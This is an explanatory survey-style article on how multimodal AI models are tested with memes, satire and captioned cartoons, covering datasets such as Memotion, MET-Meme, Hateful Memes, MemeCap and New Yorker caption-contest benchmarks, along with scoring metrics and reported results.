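# Visual metaphor, satire and humour in memes and cartoons as a test of multimodal models

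## From labelling memes to explaining them

A multimodal model is an AI system that takes images and text as input and answers in text. Researchers test such models on memes and cartoons because these images usually mean something other than what they show. A reader has to combine the picture, the words and some shared knowledge to work out what the maker wanted to convey. In the 2020 contests, programs only had to sort memes under labels such as "funny" or "sarcastic", but many newer tests require models to explain the meaning in writing.

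In one meme, water pours towards a glass but spills away before reaching it. That is a literal description of the image. Labels would add that the image is a metaphor, and perhaps that its sentiment is negative and its intention is to amuse. Neither the description nor the labels give the intended meaning, which is what the maker wanted a competent audience to understand. Here, the intended meaning is that the information never goes in. Zhou, Mohammad and colleagues (2026), in *I Came, I Saw, I Explained*, gave this meme to eight multimodal models. All eight correctly labelled it a metaphor, but they overlooked the spill and took the picture to symbolise how people absorb information, which is close to the opposite of the intended meaning.

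Better visual recognition would not have fixed every failure. Another meme in the study mocks people who will spend $1,000 on a phone but resent paying 99 cents for an app. Half of the models failed to interpret it, which Zhou and colleagues attributed to a lack of social experience. A model may list every object in such a picture and choose suitable labels for it, yet still fail to identify whom the joke is about.

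### Memes, cartoons and satire

In these tests, an internet meme is a picture with a short text. *memeBot* (2020), a paper on generating memes automatically, describes the usual meme as a template image plus a caption. A template is a recurring picture or layout that carries a conventional meaning into each new caption. The "One Does Not Simply" template, for instance, comes from a scene in the *Lord of the Rings* films and implies that whatever the caption describes is harder than it sounds. Anyone who knows the template understands that part of the joke before reading the caption.

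An editorial cartoon comments on a current event or public figure, usually in a single newspaper drawing. A comic strip spreads its content over several panels, so the reader must keep track of the characters and how one event led to another. Satire is humour that criticises a person, group, institution or habit, and it can appear in any of these formats.

The survey *Computational Humor with Multimodal LLMs* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) names four recurring devices: incongruity, analogy, exaggeration and narrative. Incongruity is a clash between what an image or text leads the reader to expect and what it delivers. Analogy includes visual metaphor, in which a picture presents one thing in terms of another, as in the meme with the glass. Narrative is the setup and payoff of a strip.

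### How a multimodal model turns an image into an answer

A multimodal model typically joins an image encoder to a language model. The encoder cuts the picture into a grid of small squares. A picture of 224 by 224 pixels, for example, gives 196 squares of 16 by 16 pixels. The encoder flattens each square into a list of numbers and multiplies it by a matrix whose values are learned in training. The result is a vector, a list of numbers that summarises the square. In *Multi-Granular Multimodal Clue Fusion for Meme Understanding*, Zheng, Fei and colleagues (2025) write this step as z = rE, where r is the flattened square and E is the matrix. They then add numbers that record the square's position in the picture. In later layers the vectors influence one another, so the vector for a patch of fur comes to carry information about the cat around it.

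A connecting layer converts these picture vectors into the format the language model uses for words. The language model processes the picture and the accompanying text as one sequence and produces its answer one piece at a time, each piece depending on everything before it. It has no separate component for jokes. If the encoder passes on too little about the spilling water, the language model will guess from what usually appears with water, a glass and a caption about information.

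The text that accompanies the picture includes the prompt, which is the instruction from the user or researcher. Zhou and colleagues began theirs by telling the model to act as an expert linguistic annotator. They then defined one figurative device, such as metaphor, and asked for a "yes" or "no" with an explanation that referred to the relevant parts of the image or the words. They gave no worked examples, an approach known as zero-shot prompting. Changing the wording to ask for a score between 0 and 1 instead of a yes or no moved the results by up to about four percentage points.

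### Memotion and MET-Meme

In a typical program of 2020, one network processed the picture, another processed the caption, and a last step combined their outputs to choose among fixed labels. The program could not express an interpretation of the meme, so its makers could only check whether it had picked the right label.

In *SemEval-2020 Task 8*, Sharma, Bhageria and colleagues (2020) describe how they labelled memes for Memotion, a contest for research teams. They gathered memes through Google's image search under 52 popular headings, including Trump, Hillary and Minions, and kept those with a clear background picture and English text. Five paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, labelled each of the 9,871 memes in the finished set, and the majority label was used. The workers rated sentiment on a five-step scale from very negative to very positive,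 graded humour, sarcasm and offence in four steps each, and noted whether the meme was motivational.

By these labels, 76% of the memes are funny, 79% are sarcastic and 64% are offensive, and about a third are both offensive and motivational. The categories overlap so much that a label alone says little about any particular meme. One of the organisers' examples shows a man trying to read a tiny piece of paper, with a caption about tutorials on software that recognises text in images. The joke is that hardly any such tutorials exist, and Sharma and colleagues point out that anyone who processes only the caption will miss it. The workers' labels for humour and sarcasm don't record that the joke is about the lack of tutorials.

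*Overview of Memotion 3* (2023) describes the contest's third edition, which moved to memes that mix Hindi and English but still used the same questions about sentiment, humour, sarcasm, offence and motivation. Facebook's Hateful Memes challenge of 2020 used only a single label, hateful or not.

*MET-Meme* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2022) added metaphor to the labels. Its 10,045 pairs of image and text, 4,000 in English and 6,045 in Chinese, are labelled for sentiment, intention, degree of offensiveness and whether they contain a metaphor. At least three graduate students and two research assistants with relevant training labelled each meme, a more expert group than Memotion's annotators. They still chose the intention from a short list of categories, so they could record the general type of aim a meme had but not the specific aim.

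### Accuracy, precision, recall and F1

Accuracy is the share of answers that are right, so 70 correct labels on 100 memes make 70%. The figure means little unless the reader knows what a program could score without looking at the memes. Choosing at random among five options is right 20% of the time on average. When one label is much more common than the rest, always choosing it does better still. *gundapusunil at SemEval-2020 Task 8* (2020), by one of the Memotion teams, reports 4,160 positive, 2,200 neutral and 630 negative memes in the training data. A program that always answered "positive" would reach an accuracy of about 60% on that data.

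Precision and recall measure two kinds of error. Suppose a test set contains 50 sarcastic memes, and a model marks 40 memes as sarcastic, 30 of them correctly. Precision is the share of marked memes that are sarcastic, here 30 out of 40, or 0.75. Recall is the share of sarcastic memes that the model marked, here 30 out of 50, or 0.60. F1 combines them as 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall), which gives 0.67. F1 falls when a model marks too many memes, which lowers precision, or too few, which lowers recall.

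Memotion's organisers scored entries by macro F1, the average of the F1 scores for each label. On the training data, a program that always answers "positive" would score 0.75 for positive memes and zero for the other two kinds, an average of 0.25. Sharma and colleagues report that the best sentiment entry reached 0.35. For deciding whether a meme was humorous, sarcastic, offensive or motivational, the best average was 0.52. Given the proportions in the dataset, tossing a coin for each label would score about 0.48. Only nine teams beat the organisers' own simple program, which scored 0.50.

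Scores on *MET-Meme* look much better at first. Zheng and colleagues trained a network that recognised metaphor in the English memes with 87.5% accuracy, against 48% for intention and 34% for sentiment. But their network was also given a written statement of the metaphor's source and target, the thing in the picture and the thing it stands for, which is a large part of the answer. Also, most of the memes are literal. Zhou and colleagues found 1,054 metaphorical ones with text in the English part, so a program that always answered "literal" would be right roughly 74% of the time. ResNet-50, an older network that was given only the pictures, reached 80%.

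The same arithmetic applies to the glass example. For their own test on English memes from this dataset, Zhou and colleagues matched the 1,054 metaphorical memes with an equal number of literal ones. A program that called everything a metaphor would have a precision of 0.50 and a recall of 1, giving an F1 of 0.667. The eight models scored between 0.667 and 0.709. On sarcasm, tested with memes from the second edition of Memotion, always answering "yes" would score 0.634, and no model scored above 0.635. Zhou and colleagues found that all eight models strongly favoured figurative labels, so the correct label for the glass is almost no evidence that any of them understood it. The models were versions of Aya-Vision, Gemma 3 and Qwen2.5-VL, and stronger ones have appeared since, including newer Gemma and Qwen models.

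### Recognition, interpretation and generation

In their survey, Liang and colleagues sort the tasks in this field into three levels. Recognition means detecting or classifying properties of an image, such as whether it is humorous, whom it targets and how strong the effect is. Interpretation means explaining why the image is funny, satirical or ironic. Generation means producing something new, such as a caption or a punchline, and they treat it as a frontier that requires at least some understanding.

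Memotion and the label tasks of *MET-Meme* test recognition, which a model can achieve through shortcuts, surface cues that let it answer correctly without understanding the image. If most memes with a certain grumpy cat in the training data are sarcastic, a network can learn to answer "sarcastic" whenever the cat appears, and it will be right most of the time. Memes are especially prone to this problem because their templates are meant to be reused. Liang and colleagues therefore call accuracy and F1 weak proxies for understanding, and warn that gains in predicting labels may not carry over to explanation.

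They also separate two grades of explanation. A descriptive one paraphrases the joke or lists its cues, while a mechanism-grounded one identifies the particular conflict, analogy or target that produces the effect. For the glass, "a joke about taking in information" would be descriptive. The better, mechanism-grounded explanation would be that the water stands for information, the glass for the person who should receive it, and the spill for the failure to take it in.

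Dataset makers also moved from labels towards explanations. MemeIntent, which Park and colleagues published in 2024, replaced the intent label with a written description of what the meme's author was trying to do, which a model has to produce itself. *MemeCap* (2023) provides written captions for a meme's meaning and its literal content, along with its metaphors. *BanglaMemeX* (2026) has both Memotion's labels and written explanations for its 3,000 memes in Bangla. Three linguistics students annotated them at an average of ten minutes a meme, or 500 hours for a single pass through the set. The time required partly explains why Liang and colleagues find the interpretation datasets smaller and culturally narrower than the recognition ones. Both kinds remain in use. *Beyond the Literal* (2026), for instance, tests models on classifying intent in MET-Meme and on writing out the intent behind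 a Reddit post that contains a meme.

Models' explanations of memes reveal differences that their labels hide. Zhou and colleagues had two people rate the explanations for 90 memes from 0 to 4 on seven criteria. The largest Qwen model, with 72 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network), had the best average F1 of the eight models. Yet the raters scored it level with or slightly below the 32-billion-parameter version on every criterion except faithfulness, which requires that an explanation invent nothing. Three of the smaller or weaker models averaged below 2 for correctness, meaning the raters generally disagreed with their interpretations. In one case, the largest Qwen model labelled a motivational meme sarcastic and then explained that it contained no sarcasm.

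A wrong label also doesn't prove that a model has misunderstood a meme. Two of the memes were officially labelled "not sarcastic", but the largest version of Gemma 3 called one of them sarcastic and the largest Qwen model called the other sarcastic. Both raters found the explanations convincing. People disagree about such labels too. For FigMemes, a 2022 dataset of political memes with six kinds of figurative meaning, three annotators reached a Fleiss' kappa of 0.42, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. According to Zhou and colleagues, the papers introducing MET-Meme and the second Memotion set report no comparable figure for metaphor or sarcasm.

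## How picture and words make meaning together

A meme's picture and words may each mean something different on their own, as the spilling water does without its caption. In *Rhetoric of the Image*, the French critic Roland Barthes (1977) distinguished two ways words can work with a picture, anchorage and relay. He took his examples from advertising, where he could be sure the meaning was intentional.

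### Anchorage and relay

Barthes held that every picture has several possible meanings, and that viewers pick some and ignore others. He used the term "anchorage" for words that narrow the choice. The simplest kind identifies what the picture shows. One advertisement he describes shows a plateful of something hard to make out, with the caption "rice and tuna fish with mushrooms". Anchorage can also guide interpretation. An advertisement for d'Arcy preserves shows a few fruits scattered around a ladder, which could suggest a poor harvest. The caption, "as if from your own garden", steers the viewer towards the more flattering idea of natural produce from a private garden. Barthes called this a form of control. He thought that outside advertising it mainly served ideology, since the words lead the reader to a meaning that someone chose in advance.

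In relay, the words and the picture each supply part of the message, and the reader combines them into one story. Barthes found it mainly in cartoons and comic strips, where the words are usually a scrap of dialogue. It also occurs in a meme from *MemeCap* that shows SpongeBob eagerly watching television, with text about the person posting it reading a 153-comment argument from seven years ago. The reader learns from the text what the person is doing and from the picture that they enjoy it, and so understands the meme to mean that other people's old arguments are entertaining.

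Barthes noted that both relations can occur in one image, and which one dominates matters a good deal for a test. A model that hadn't seen the picture in the d'Arcy advertisement could still infer from the caption that the preserves are supposed to seem natural. Without the picture of SpongeBob, it would have to guess whether the poster enjoyed the argument or regretted the lost evening.

### What a template adds

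Readers can also use a template's convention to work out how the new words relate to each other. In one well-known template, the rapper Drake turns away from something in the upper panel and points approvingly at something in the lower one. A user might write "washing the pan" beside the first and "leaving it to soak until Thursday" beside the second. Neither phrase expresses a preference, but by convention Drake stands for whoever posted the meme and the phrases are the things he is choosing between. The meme therefore reads as a confession of laziness, which it would not if the phrases were swapped.

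Linguists use the word "construction" for a pattern that speakers learn as a whole, with a meaning that its separate words don't supply. In "the bigger, the better", for example, the pattern itself expresses that one thing increases with another. Dancygier proposes in *Inter-modal constructions* to extend the study of constructions to things that rely on both language and image, such as memes. In *Uncovering the linguistic rules at play in internet memes*, Dancygier and Vandelanotte (2025) see the same way of thinking spreading beyond the internet, for example into a mural and new forms of advertising.

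On one account, a picture can fill a grammatical role. A caption might read "When you finally sit down and the doorbell rings", above a face in despair. The "when" clause needs a main clause, and the picture takes its place. Another caption might read "Borrows your pen, never gives it back", over a photograph of a smirking student. The verbs have no subject, so the reader takes the student, or rather the type of person he represents, as the subject. In many memes the top and bottom lines also serve different functions. "One Does Not Simply" memes keep the top line and change the bottom one, and a single frame from the film is enough to remind readers of the whole scene.

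In *Memes in Digital Culture* (2014), the media scholar Limor Shifman defines an internet meme as a group of items that share features of content, form or stance, whose makers know of the other items, and which many users circulate, imitate or alter online. By this definition, a single captioned picture is only one member of a meme, and part of its meaning comes from the other members. A test that presents pictures one at a time leaves out the others, so a model has to know them already.

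### Shared, separate and joint information

Barthes's terms describe how a single image works. A researcher who is building a test also needs to know how much of the answer depends on the picture, on the words and on their combination. Paul Pu Liang, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying & Modeling Multimodal Interactions*, measure this with partial information decomposition, a method from information theory. (Paul Pu Liang is not the Liang of the humour survey.)

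Information theory measures uncertainty in bits. If half of a set of memes are mean and half are kind, the label of a randomly chosen meme carries one bit of uncertainty, the same as a coin toss. The information a picture gives about the label is the average drop in that uncertainty once someone sees the picture. The decomposition splits the total information from picture and words into four amounts, none of them negative:

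- **Redundancy** is information that the picture and the words share, as when a crying face appears with the words "so sad".
- **Picture uniqueness** is information that only the picture gives.
- **Text uniqueness** is information that only the words give, as with an open insult printed over a landscape.
- **Synergy** is information that appears only when someone has both.

The picture and the words, each taken alone, therefore give the redundant information plus their own unique part. *Multimodal Fusion Interactions* (2023), from the same group, has a version that people can apply by eye. It treats the information as redundant when the picture, the words and the two together all lead to a similar answer, and as synergistic when seeing both changes the answer.

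An invented example shows pure synergy. It pairs each of two pictures, a skunk and a bunch of roses, with each of two captions, "You smell like this" and "You smell nothing like this". Each of the four resulting memes makes up a quarter of the dataset.

| | "You smell like this" | "You smell nothing like this" |
|---|---|---|
| **Skunk** | mean | kind |
| **Roses** | kind | mean |

Half of the memes are mean, so there is one bit of uncertainty about the label. One skunk meme is mean and the other is kind, so for someone who sees only the skunk, the chance that the meme is mean is still one in two. The same is true of the roses and of each caption. The picture alone therefore gives 1 − 1 = 0 bits of information about the label, and so do the words alone. Seeing both makes the label certain, which gives 1 − 0 = 1 bit. The picture's redundant and unique information add up to zero and neither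 can be negative, so both are zero. The words' unique information is zero for the same reason, which means the whole bit is synergy.

Paul Pu Liang and colleagues' formal definition gives the same result. They consider every possible dataset in which each picture and each caption goes with each label as often as in the real one, but pictures and captions may be paired differently. Synergy is the total information about the label in the real dataset minus the lowest total in any of these alternatives. In the smell example, one alternative contains all eight combinations of picture, caption and label equally often. There, knowing both the picture and the caption gives no information about the label, so the lowest total is 0 and the synergy is 1 − 0 = 1 bit. Logicians call the pattern in the smell example "exclusive or", and both of the group's estimation methods recovered its values exactly.

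Real datasets are harder to measure, because photographs rarely repeat. The exact method can handle about a hundred possible values for each input, so they first grouped similar images and text into clusters. For video, they used a neural network to approximate the answer. On MUStARD, a set of video clips for detecting sarcasm, they estimated 0.30 bits of synergy for one pair of inputs, against 0.14 of redundancy and 0.01 for each unique part. This fits the usual idea that a sarcastic speaker's delivery contradicts the words. The models they trained had the most difficulty learning synergy, capturing an average of 0.21 bits across ten designs, compared with 0.41 of redundancy.

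People do not always agree on where the meaning comes from either. Three annotators rated 50 items from each of several datasets for the same four quantities. On the humour and sarcasm datasets, they agreed slightly less than expected by chance on how much meaning came from the words alone and how much came from the words and picture together.

To test a finished model, researchers often use a cruder method called modality ablation, in which they remove the picture or the words and see how the answers change, as Zhou and colleagues did in 2026. The decomposition helps interpret the results. Paul Pu Liang and colleagues found that accuracy dropped sharply when the missing input had a lot of unique information. It could also drop when the input had almost none, because removing the input also removed the synergy. In the smell example, removing either half would reduce a perfect model to guessing.

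### Benign confounders in the Hateful Memes challenge

In *The Hateful Memes Challenge* (2020), Kiela, Firooz and colleagues at Facebook tried to build this dependence into a dataset. They were reacting to earlier tests on which programs had done well with little use of the picture. In visual question answering, for instance, simple programs had scored remarkably well because the wording of a question often suggested its answer.

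Their remedy was the benign confounder, a minimal change to the picture or words that turns a hateful meme into a harmless one. They illustrate it with an insult that is not in the dataset. "Love the way you smell today" is mean over a picture of a skunk but a compliment over a picture of roses. If the skunk stays and the caption becomes "skunks have a very particular smell", the meme is a plain statement. A program that has learned to associate the skunk or the caption with meanness will get one of the altered versions wrong.

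To build the dataset, Kiela and colleagues started from more than a million images in public social media groups in the United States. Filtering left 162,000 memes, and human checks reduced these to about 46,000 candidates. The annotators removed memes with slurs, because a slur can reveal the answer from the text alone. They then rebuilt each meme on a stock photograph from Getty Images, which resolved the licensing problem, and discarded it if no photograph preserved the meaning. This step probably removed many memes that depend on a famous template, such as the Drake meme, because a stock photograph can't replace the template.

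Annotators with four hours of training then rated the rebuilt memes. They counted a meme as hateful if it attacked people for characteristics such as race, religion, sex or disability. Attacks on terrorist groups did not count, nor did attacks on famous people for reasons unrelated to such characteristics. Wherever they could, the annotators made confounders, which are harmless variants of the hateful memes. If no change of words could make a meme harmless, they concluded that the picture was hateful by itself. The finished set has 10,000 memes, and annotation took an average of 27 minutes per meme.

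Confounders of this kind reduce what a reader can learn from the picture or the caption alone, but do not eliminate it. The skunk and the roses can be paired with Kiela and colleagues' two captions in four ways, and only one of the four memes is mean. A reader who sees only the roses, or only the caption about skunks, knows that the meme is harmless. If the four are equally common, the decomposition gives 0.31 bits of redundancy and 0.5 bits of synergy.

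A model can also get part of the actual test set right without combining picture and words. Of its 1,000 memes, 40% are hateful only through the combination and 10% are hateful through one half alone, nearly always the words. Another 20% are confounders with a new picture, 20% are confounders with new words, and 10% are ordinary harmless memes. A program that read only the words could score 60% by spotting the openly hateful captions and calling everything else harmless. The new captions may offer another shortcut. According to *Detecting Hate Speech in Multi-modal Memes* (2020), most of the hateful memes became harmless when given a caption that describes the picture. A model could learn that descriptive captions are safe without working out what was hateful about the original.

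### Scores on Hateful Memes since 2020

Half of the test memes are hateful, so guessing gives 50% accuracy. In tests by Kiela and colleagues, two networks given only the picture reached 52.7% and 52.4%. BERT, a language model given only the words, reached 62.8%, close to the 60% that a model could score by catching only the openly hateful captions. Averaging the outputs of a picture network and a text network raised accuracy only slightly, to 63.2%. Their best combined model, a version of Visual BERT already trained on captioned photographs, reached 69.5%. *Detecting Hate Speech in Memes Using Multimodal Deep Learning Approaches* (2020) gives an older best figure of 64.7%.

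Trained human annotators who had not made the original labels scored 84.7%, and each batch of their work fell between 83% and 87%. The 15-point gap between them and the best model was the main result in 2020. For the contest, the organisers prepared a harder test of 2,000 memes. *A Multimodal Framework for the Detection of Hateful Memes* (2020) describes the confounders that the organisers added because VisualBERT got them wrong.

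Later work raised doubts about how much the dataset had forced programs to use both picture and words. Aggarwal, Mehrabanian and colleagues (2024), in *Text or Image?*, found that the text accounted for 83% of the decisions of hateful-meme classifiers on average. Their classifiers also scored 0.18 higher in F1 on text confounders than on image confounders, as one would expect if they relied mostly on the text. Kirk, Jun and colleagues (2021), in *Memes in the Wild*, compared the dataset with memes from Pinterest, which included screenshots of conversations and text on plain backgrounds as well as traditional memes. Programs also had to extract the captions from the Pinterest images, a source of errors that Facebook's ready-made captions had avoided.

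General multimodal models did not close the gap without fine-tuning, which means further training on labelled memes from the dataset. Mei, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Improved Fine-Tuning of Large Multimodal Models for Hateful Meme Detection*, report 65.0% for OpenAI's GPT-4o, barely better than BERT given only the text. Qwen2-VL-7B, a small open model, scored 63.2%, and 63.8% when the prompt included four labelled examples. Ordinary fine-tuning raised its score to 78.6%. It reached 82.1% with a method that also trains it to place memes with the same label close together in its internal representation, and similar-looking memes with opposite labels further apart.

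By September 2026 the gap between models and people had almost closed. In *Learn Before You Judge*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026) raised Qwen2.5-VL-7B's score from 63.4% to 83.5% by training it in three stages. They first used AI agents to look up background on each training meme in Wikipedia and write notes on what its text conveys, what its picture conveys and how the two convey meaning together. The model trained on these notes, then on the labels alone, and finally on the memes it was least sure about. Training on the notes and then the labels gave 81.9%, compared with 75.6% for labels alone. Training the model to write an explanation and a label in the same answer gave only 72.0%.

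| Year | System | Accuracy on Hateful Memes |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | Best picture-only network | 52.7% |
| 2020 | BERT, text only | 62.8% |
| 2020 | Visual BERT, picture and text | 69.5% |
| 2020 | Trained human annotators | 84.7% |
| 2025 | GPT-4o, no training on the task | 65.0% |
| 2025 | Qwen2-VL-7B, best fine-tuning | 82.1% |
| 2026 | Qwen2.5-VL-7B, no training on the task | 63.4% |
| 2026 | Qwen2.5-VL-7B, three-stage fine-tuning | 83.5% |

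Near-human accuracy on this set is weaker evidence of understanding than it seems, because some of the gain comes from learning how its particular annotators applied the labels. Mei and colleagues tested this by moving models between datasets. LLaVA-1.5-7B, another small open model, scored 79.1% on HarMeme, a set of political memes about COVID-19, after ordinary fine-tuning on that set, but only 48.5% after fine-tuning on Hateful Memes instead. Their own method recovered most of the loss by classifying each meme through a vote among the labels of similar memes. However, Xu and colleagues found that their training improved explanations as well as labels. Human raters' average score for the soundness of the model's explanations rose from 2.14 to 3.67 on a five-point scale, while readability rose only from 4.47 to 4.79.

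Xu and colleagues left out closed models such as OpenAI's because safety filters may block responses to the most harmful memes. *Small Cues, Big Consequences* (2026) compares leading models, including closed ones such as GPT-5.5, on HarMeme's 354 test memes. Claude Opus 4.6 did best, with 78.8%, but the LLaVA model fine-tuned by Mei and colleagues had reached 88.2% on HarMeme a year earlier. The comparison doesn't include the newest Claude and GPT models. Part of the general models' shortfall may come from disagreement over what counts as "harmful", since they weren't given the annotators' examples.

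### MemeCap and the first written interpretations

*MemeCap*, by EunJeong Hwang and Vered Shwartz (2023), tests more directly whether models combine the picture with the words. A model has to write what the person who posted a meme was trying to convey. The dataset contains 6,384 memes from the Reddit forum r/memes, each with the title of its post. The test set has 559 of these memes, with an average of 3.4 human-written interpretations each.

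Hwang and Shwartz collected the literal description of each meme separately from its intended meaning. They first erased the text from the meme with an image-editing program, so that the words could not influence the description, and asked crowd workers to describe what remained. One such description reads "Tom cat is shaking hands with two small cats and smiling". A second group of workers saw the complete meme, its title and this description, and marked which terms in the description were metaphorical and what each stood for. In this example, Tom stands for the poster, the small cats for the poster's only two followers, and the handshake for appreciation. The title, "one of them is my alt", adds that one follower is the poster's own second account. The second group then wrote the meaning in a short caption that left out Tom and the other metaphorical figures.

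Hwang and Shwartz also examined 28 memes by hand to see where the metaphor lay. In 44%, the reader needed both picture and text to understand it. The text alone was enough in 19% and the picture alone in another 19%, while 19% had no metaphor. The sample is small, but it suggests that even among memes from a single forum, fewer than half rely on picture and text together to convey a metaphor.

MemeCap tested three models of the time: OpenFlamingo-9B, MiniGPT4 and LLaMA-7B. LLaMA could not process images, so it received a human description of the picture and the text from the meme. It did about as well as OpenFlamingo on automatic scores that compare a model's wording with human captions. The models that could see the picture evidently gained little from it beyond what a one-sentence description provides. Removing parts of MiniGPT4's input also suggested this. On one measure of overlapping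 wording, its score fell by 8.5 points without the post's title but by only 1.1 points without the meme itself.

Students in the laboratory judged captions that models and people had written for 30 memes. The models were about as good as people at writing captions of a suitable length, but trailed them by 36.6 points on correctness, 29.3 on covering the important text, 24.5 on covering the important parts of the picture and 18.4 on faithfulness. Showing OpenFlamingo a few solved examples made its captions more complete but no more correct.

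The models made a few recurring kinds of error. For the SpongeBob meme, OpenFlamingo wrote that the poster was reading a long argument from seven years ago. This repeated the text but ignored the smile, which was all the picture contributed. Another meme used a scene from *Game of Thrones* to joke about someone who gave up on Microsoft Excel at school and then needed it for an office job. OpenFlamingo's caption was about wanting to be successful in life, which neither the meme nor its title mentions. In other cases, models took the pictured objects literally or lacked the necessary background knowledge.

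These results are from 2023, and far stronger multimodal models have since replaced all three systems. Hwang and Shwartz expected that giving a model the annotated metaphors, such as "Tom" for the person posting the meme, would help it find the meaning, but the scores hardly improved and in some cases fell. They suspected that the uneven quality of the annotations was the cause. The workers could explain a meme, but they did not always know how to match each part of the picture to what it stood for.

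## Captioned cartoons and whether a model gets the joke

Every week the American magazine *The New Yorker* publishes a cartoon without a caption and invites readers to write one. The editors choose three finalists from thousands of entries, and readers vote for the winner. The winning caption makes a joke that works only with that picture, and rarely describes what the picture shows. People who can see every object and read every word sometimes still don't get the joke. Researchers have used the contest for more than a decade to test how well programs handle jokes.

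### Incongruity and its resolution

Scholars often sort theories of humour into three families, which trace it to hostility or superiority, to release from a constraint, or to incongruity. Incongruity theories suit the contest best, because most of its cartoons show a situation that is already odd, as Hessel, Marasović and colleagues note in *Do Androids Laugh at Electric Sheep?* (2022).

Incongruity-resolution theory holds that a clash alone doesn't make a joke, because the reader also has to make sense of it. On this view, getting a joke takes three steps:

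1. A set-up leads the reader to expect something.
2. A clash breaks the expectation.
3. The reader finds a rule that makes sense of the clash, though the rule may be absurd.

One contest cartoon, by Drew Dernavich, shows enormous mugs. Bennett Ellenbogen won with the caption "Can you please pass the cow?" It starts like an ordinary request at a table, and the mugs lead the reader to expect "milk" or "cream" instead of "cow." The request becomes reasonable if the amount of milk should match the size of the mug. If a normal mug needs a splash, one that big might need a whole cow's worth. The same caption would only be strange in a cartoon with normal mugs.

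Some researchers describe the clash as one between scripts, meaning a reader's expectations about what happens in a familiar situation. *HUMORCHAIN*, a 2025 paper on generating humour, uses the term "script opposition" for two conflicting scripts in one image and its title. In the mug cartoon, the scripts would be having coffee and milking a cow.

The theory explains how a reader gets a joke, but not how funny it is. Another entry for the same cartoon, "Welcome to Insomniacs Anonymous," also resolves the clash, since people who drink coffee from such mugs would never sleep. Unlike the first caption, it did not reach the final. Tests that use the contest therefore measure two abilities, getting the joke and predicting which joke people will prefer, and models have improved at them at different rates.

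### Hessel and colleagues' three tasks

Hessel and colleagues built their benchmark from 14 years of contests, with 704 usable cartoons. In the first task, matching, a model sees a cartoon and five captions and has to pick the caption that belongs to the cartoon. The other four were finalists in other weeks, so all five are good and a caption's quality doesn't help identify the right one. For the mug cartoon, the wrong choices include "Bob just came directly from work" and "They only allow one carry-on". T5-11B, a language model that received only the captions, scored 19.4%, about the 20% expected from guessing.

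In the second task, ranking, the model sees two captions for the same cartoon, one a finalist and the other not, and has to pick the better one. Hessel and colleagues first removed entries that a program could identify as poor from their text alone. They also supplemented the editors' finalists with captions the public had rated highly, so that they could score models separately against the editors' preferences and the public's.

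In the third task, the model explains the joke in its own words. Crowd workers had not written satisfactory explanations to compare against, so one of the researchers wrote 651, averaging 60 words, "as if to a friend who doesn't 'get it' yet".

Models attempted these tasks in two settings. In the "from pixels" setting, they worked from the cartoon itself. In the "from description" setting, they received human-written notes on it: a phrase for the location, a literal description, an account of what is unusual in the scene, and links to relevant Wikipedia articles. The second setting was meant to show how well a model would do if it could see as well as a person.

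The best model working from pixels was CLIP, a network trained on 400 million image-text pairs to score how well an image fits a text. After fine-tuning on the contest, it matched 62.3% of captions correctly. Three people who looked at the same cartoons scored 94.0%.

Errors in recognising what the cartoons show account for much of this gap. T5-11B matched 70.8% of captions correctly from the human notes, but only 51.8% when a vision model called OFA wrote the notes. OFA mistakenly described a cat as smoking, for example, and mice as small people or hamsters.

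Better vision would not have closed the gap completely. The May 2023 version of GPT-4, given human notes on the cartoons and five solved examples in its prompt, reached 84.5%, still almost ten points behind people who looked at the cartoons themselves. The notes also made the task easier, because their account of what is unusual often identified the clash in the picture, so GPT-4 mostly had to find the caption that resolved it.

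Both kinds of model also tended to fail on the same cartoons. When a fine-tuned GPT-3, working from the notes, chose the wrong caption, CLIP was right only 38% of the time, compared with the 62% expected if their errors had been unrelated. Hessel and colleagues could not find out what made a cartoon hard, as their best predictors did only slightly better than chance.

Three crowd workers compared each pair of explanations, and the majority decided. They preferred GPT-4's explanations to GPT-3's in 93% of cases, but preferred human explanations to GPT-4's in 68%. The second result is less clear-cut than 68% suggests, because agreement among the workers was low, at 0.21 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. All three preferred the human explanation for 39 of the 130 cartoons and GPT-4's for 8, and they split on the other 83.

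In the 39 cases where GPT-4 clearly lost, it had usually misinterpreted the scene. In one cartoon, two cavemen in a hole watch another who has a cave to himself. One of the two says, "Personally, I'm not a big fan of modern architecture." The joke is that a cave seems modern to people who live in a hole, but GPT-4 took the hole to be the modern architecture.

### Matching since 2023

Newer models that see the cartoon itself can match captions to it about as well as GPT-4 did from human notes. In *Learning to Think Like a Cartoon Captionist*, Vural, Kukul and colleagues (2026) gave the task to OpenAI's o3, a reasoning model that works through a problem in writing before it answers. It scored 83.3%, compared with 75.1% for the smaller o4-mini and 56.0% for Qwen2.5-VL-72B, an open model. OpenAI released o3 in 2025 and has released stronger models since.

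How close o3 comes to human performance depends on which people it is compared with. The 94% figure comes from three people, of whom two were benchmark authors and the third knew the project. Vural and colleagues recruited 21 non-experts, who averaged 53.0%, well below o3. A professional with long experience of the contest scored 100%. Most of the gap between the two human averages probably comes from differences in effort or in familiarity with this magazine's humour. o3 is therefore better described as between ordinary and expert readers than as below "human level".

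Memorization may also have helped the closed models. The magazine prints the finalists, and a model that was trained on a cartoon's caption can pick it out without understanding the joke. Vural and colleagues point out that OpenAI has a partnership with Condé Nast, the magazine's publisher, but add that this doesn't show o3 was trained on the captions.

### HumorBench: explaining a joke without seeing it

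A model is less likely to get a written explanation right by luck than a choice among five captions. But when people are asked which of two explanations they prefer, their answers depend on style as well as correctness. *Which LLMs Get the Joke?* (Narad, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) uses a checklist instead of preferences. Its benchmark, HumorBench, has about 300 captioned cartoons from the contest and from Cartoonstock, a commercial cartoon library. For each cartoon, annotators listed one to three "elements", short facts that any correct explanation has to include.

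In one cartoon, a man in a suit gives a speech in a forest while animals watch, with the caption "As a weasel, I need your vote." The joke's two elements are that people call politicians weasels as an insult, and that the caption uses the word to mean both the animal and the insult. How funny the joke is does not affect the score.

Instead of the cartoon itself, the models get a written description of the setting, the characters, their visible emotions and who is speaking. Unlike Hessel and colleagues' notes, this description is meant to be neutral, so the model has to identify what is odd for itself. It then explains the joke in fewer than 200 words. A model judge (a language model that grades another model's free-text answer) decides whether the explanation covers each element of the joke. Narad and colleagues used GPT-4o as the judge.

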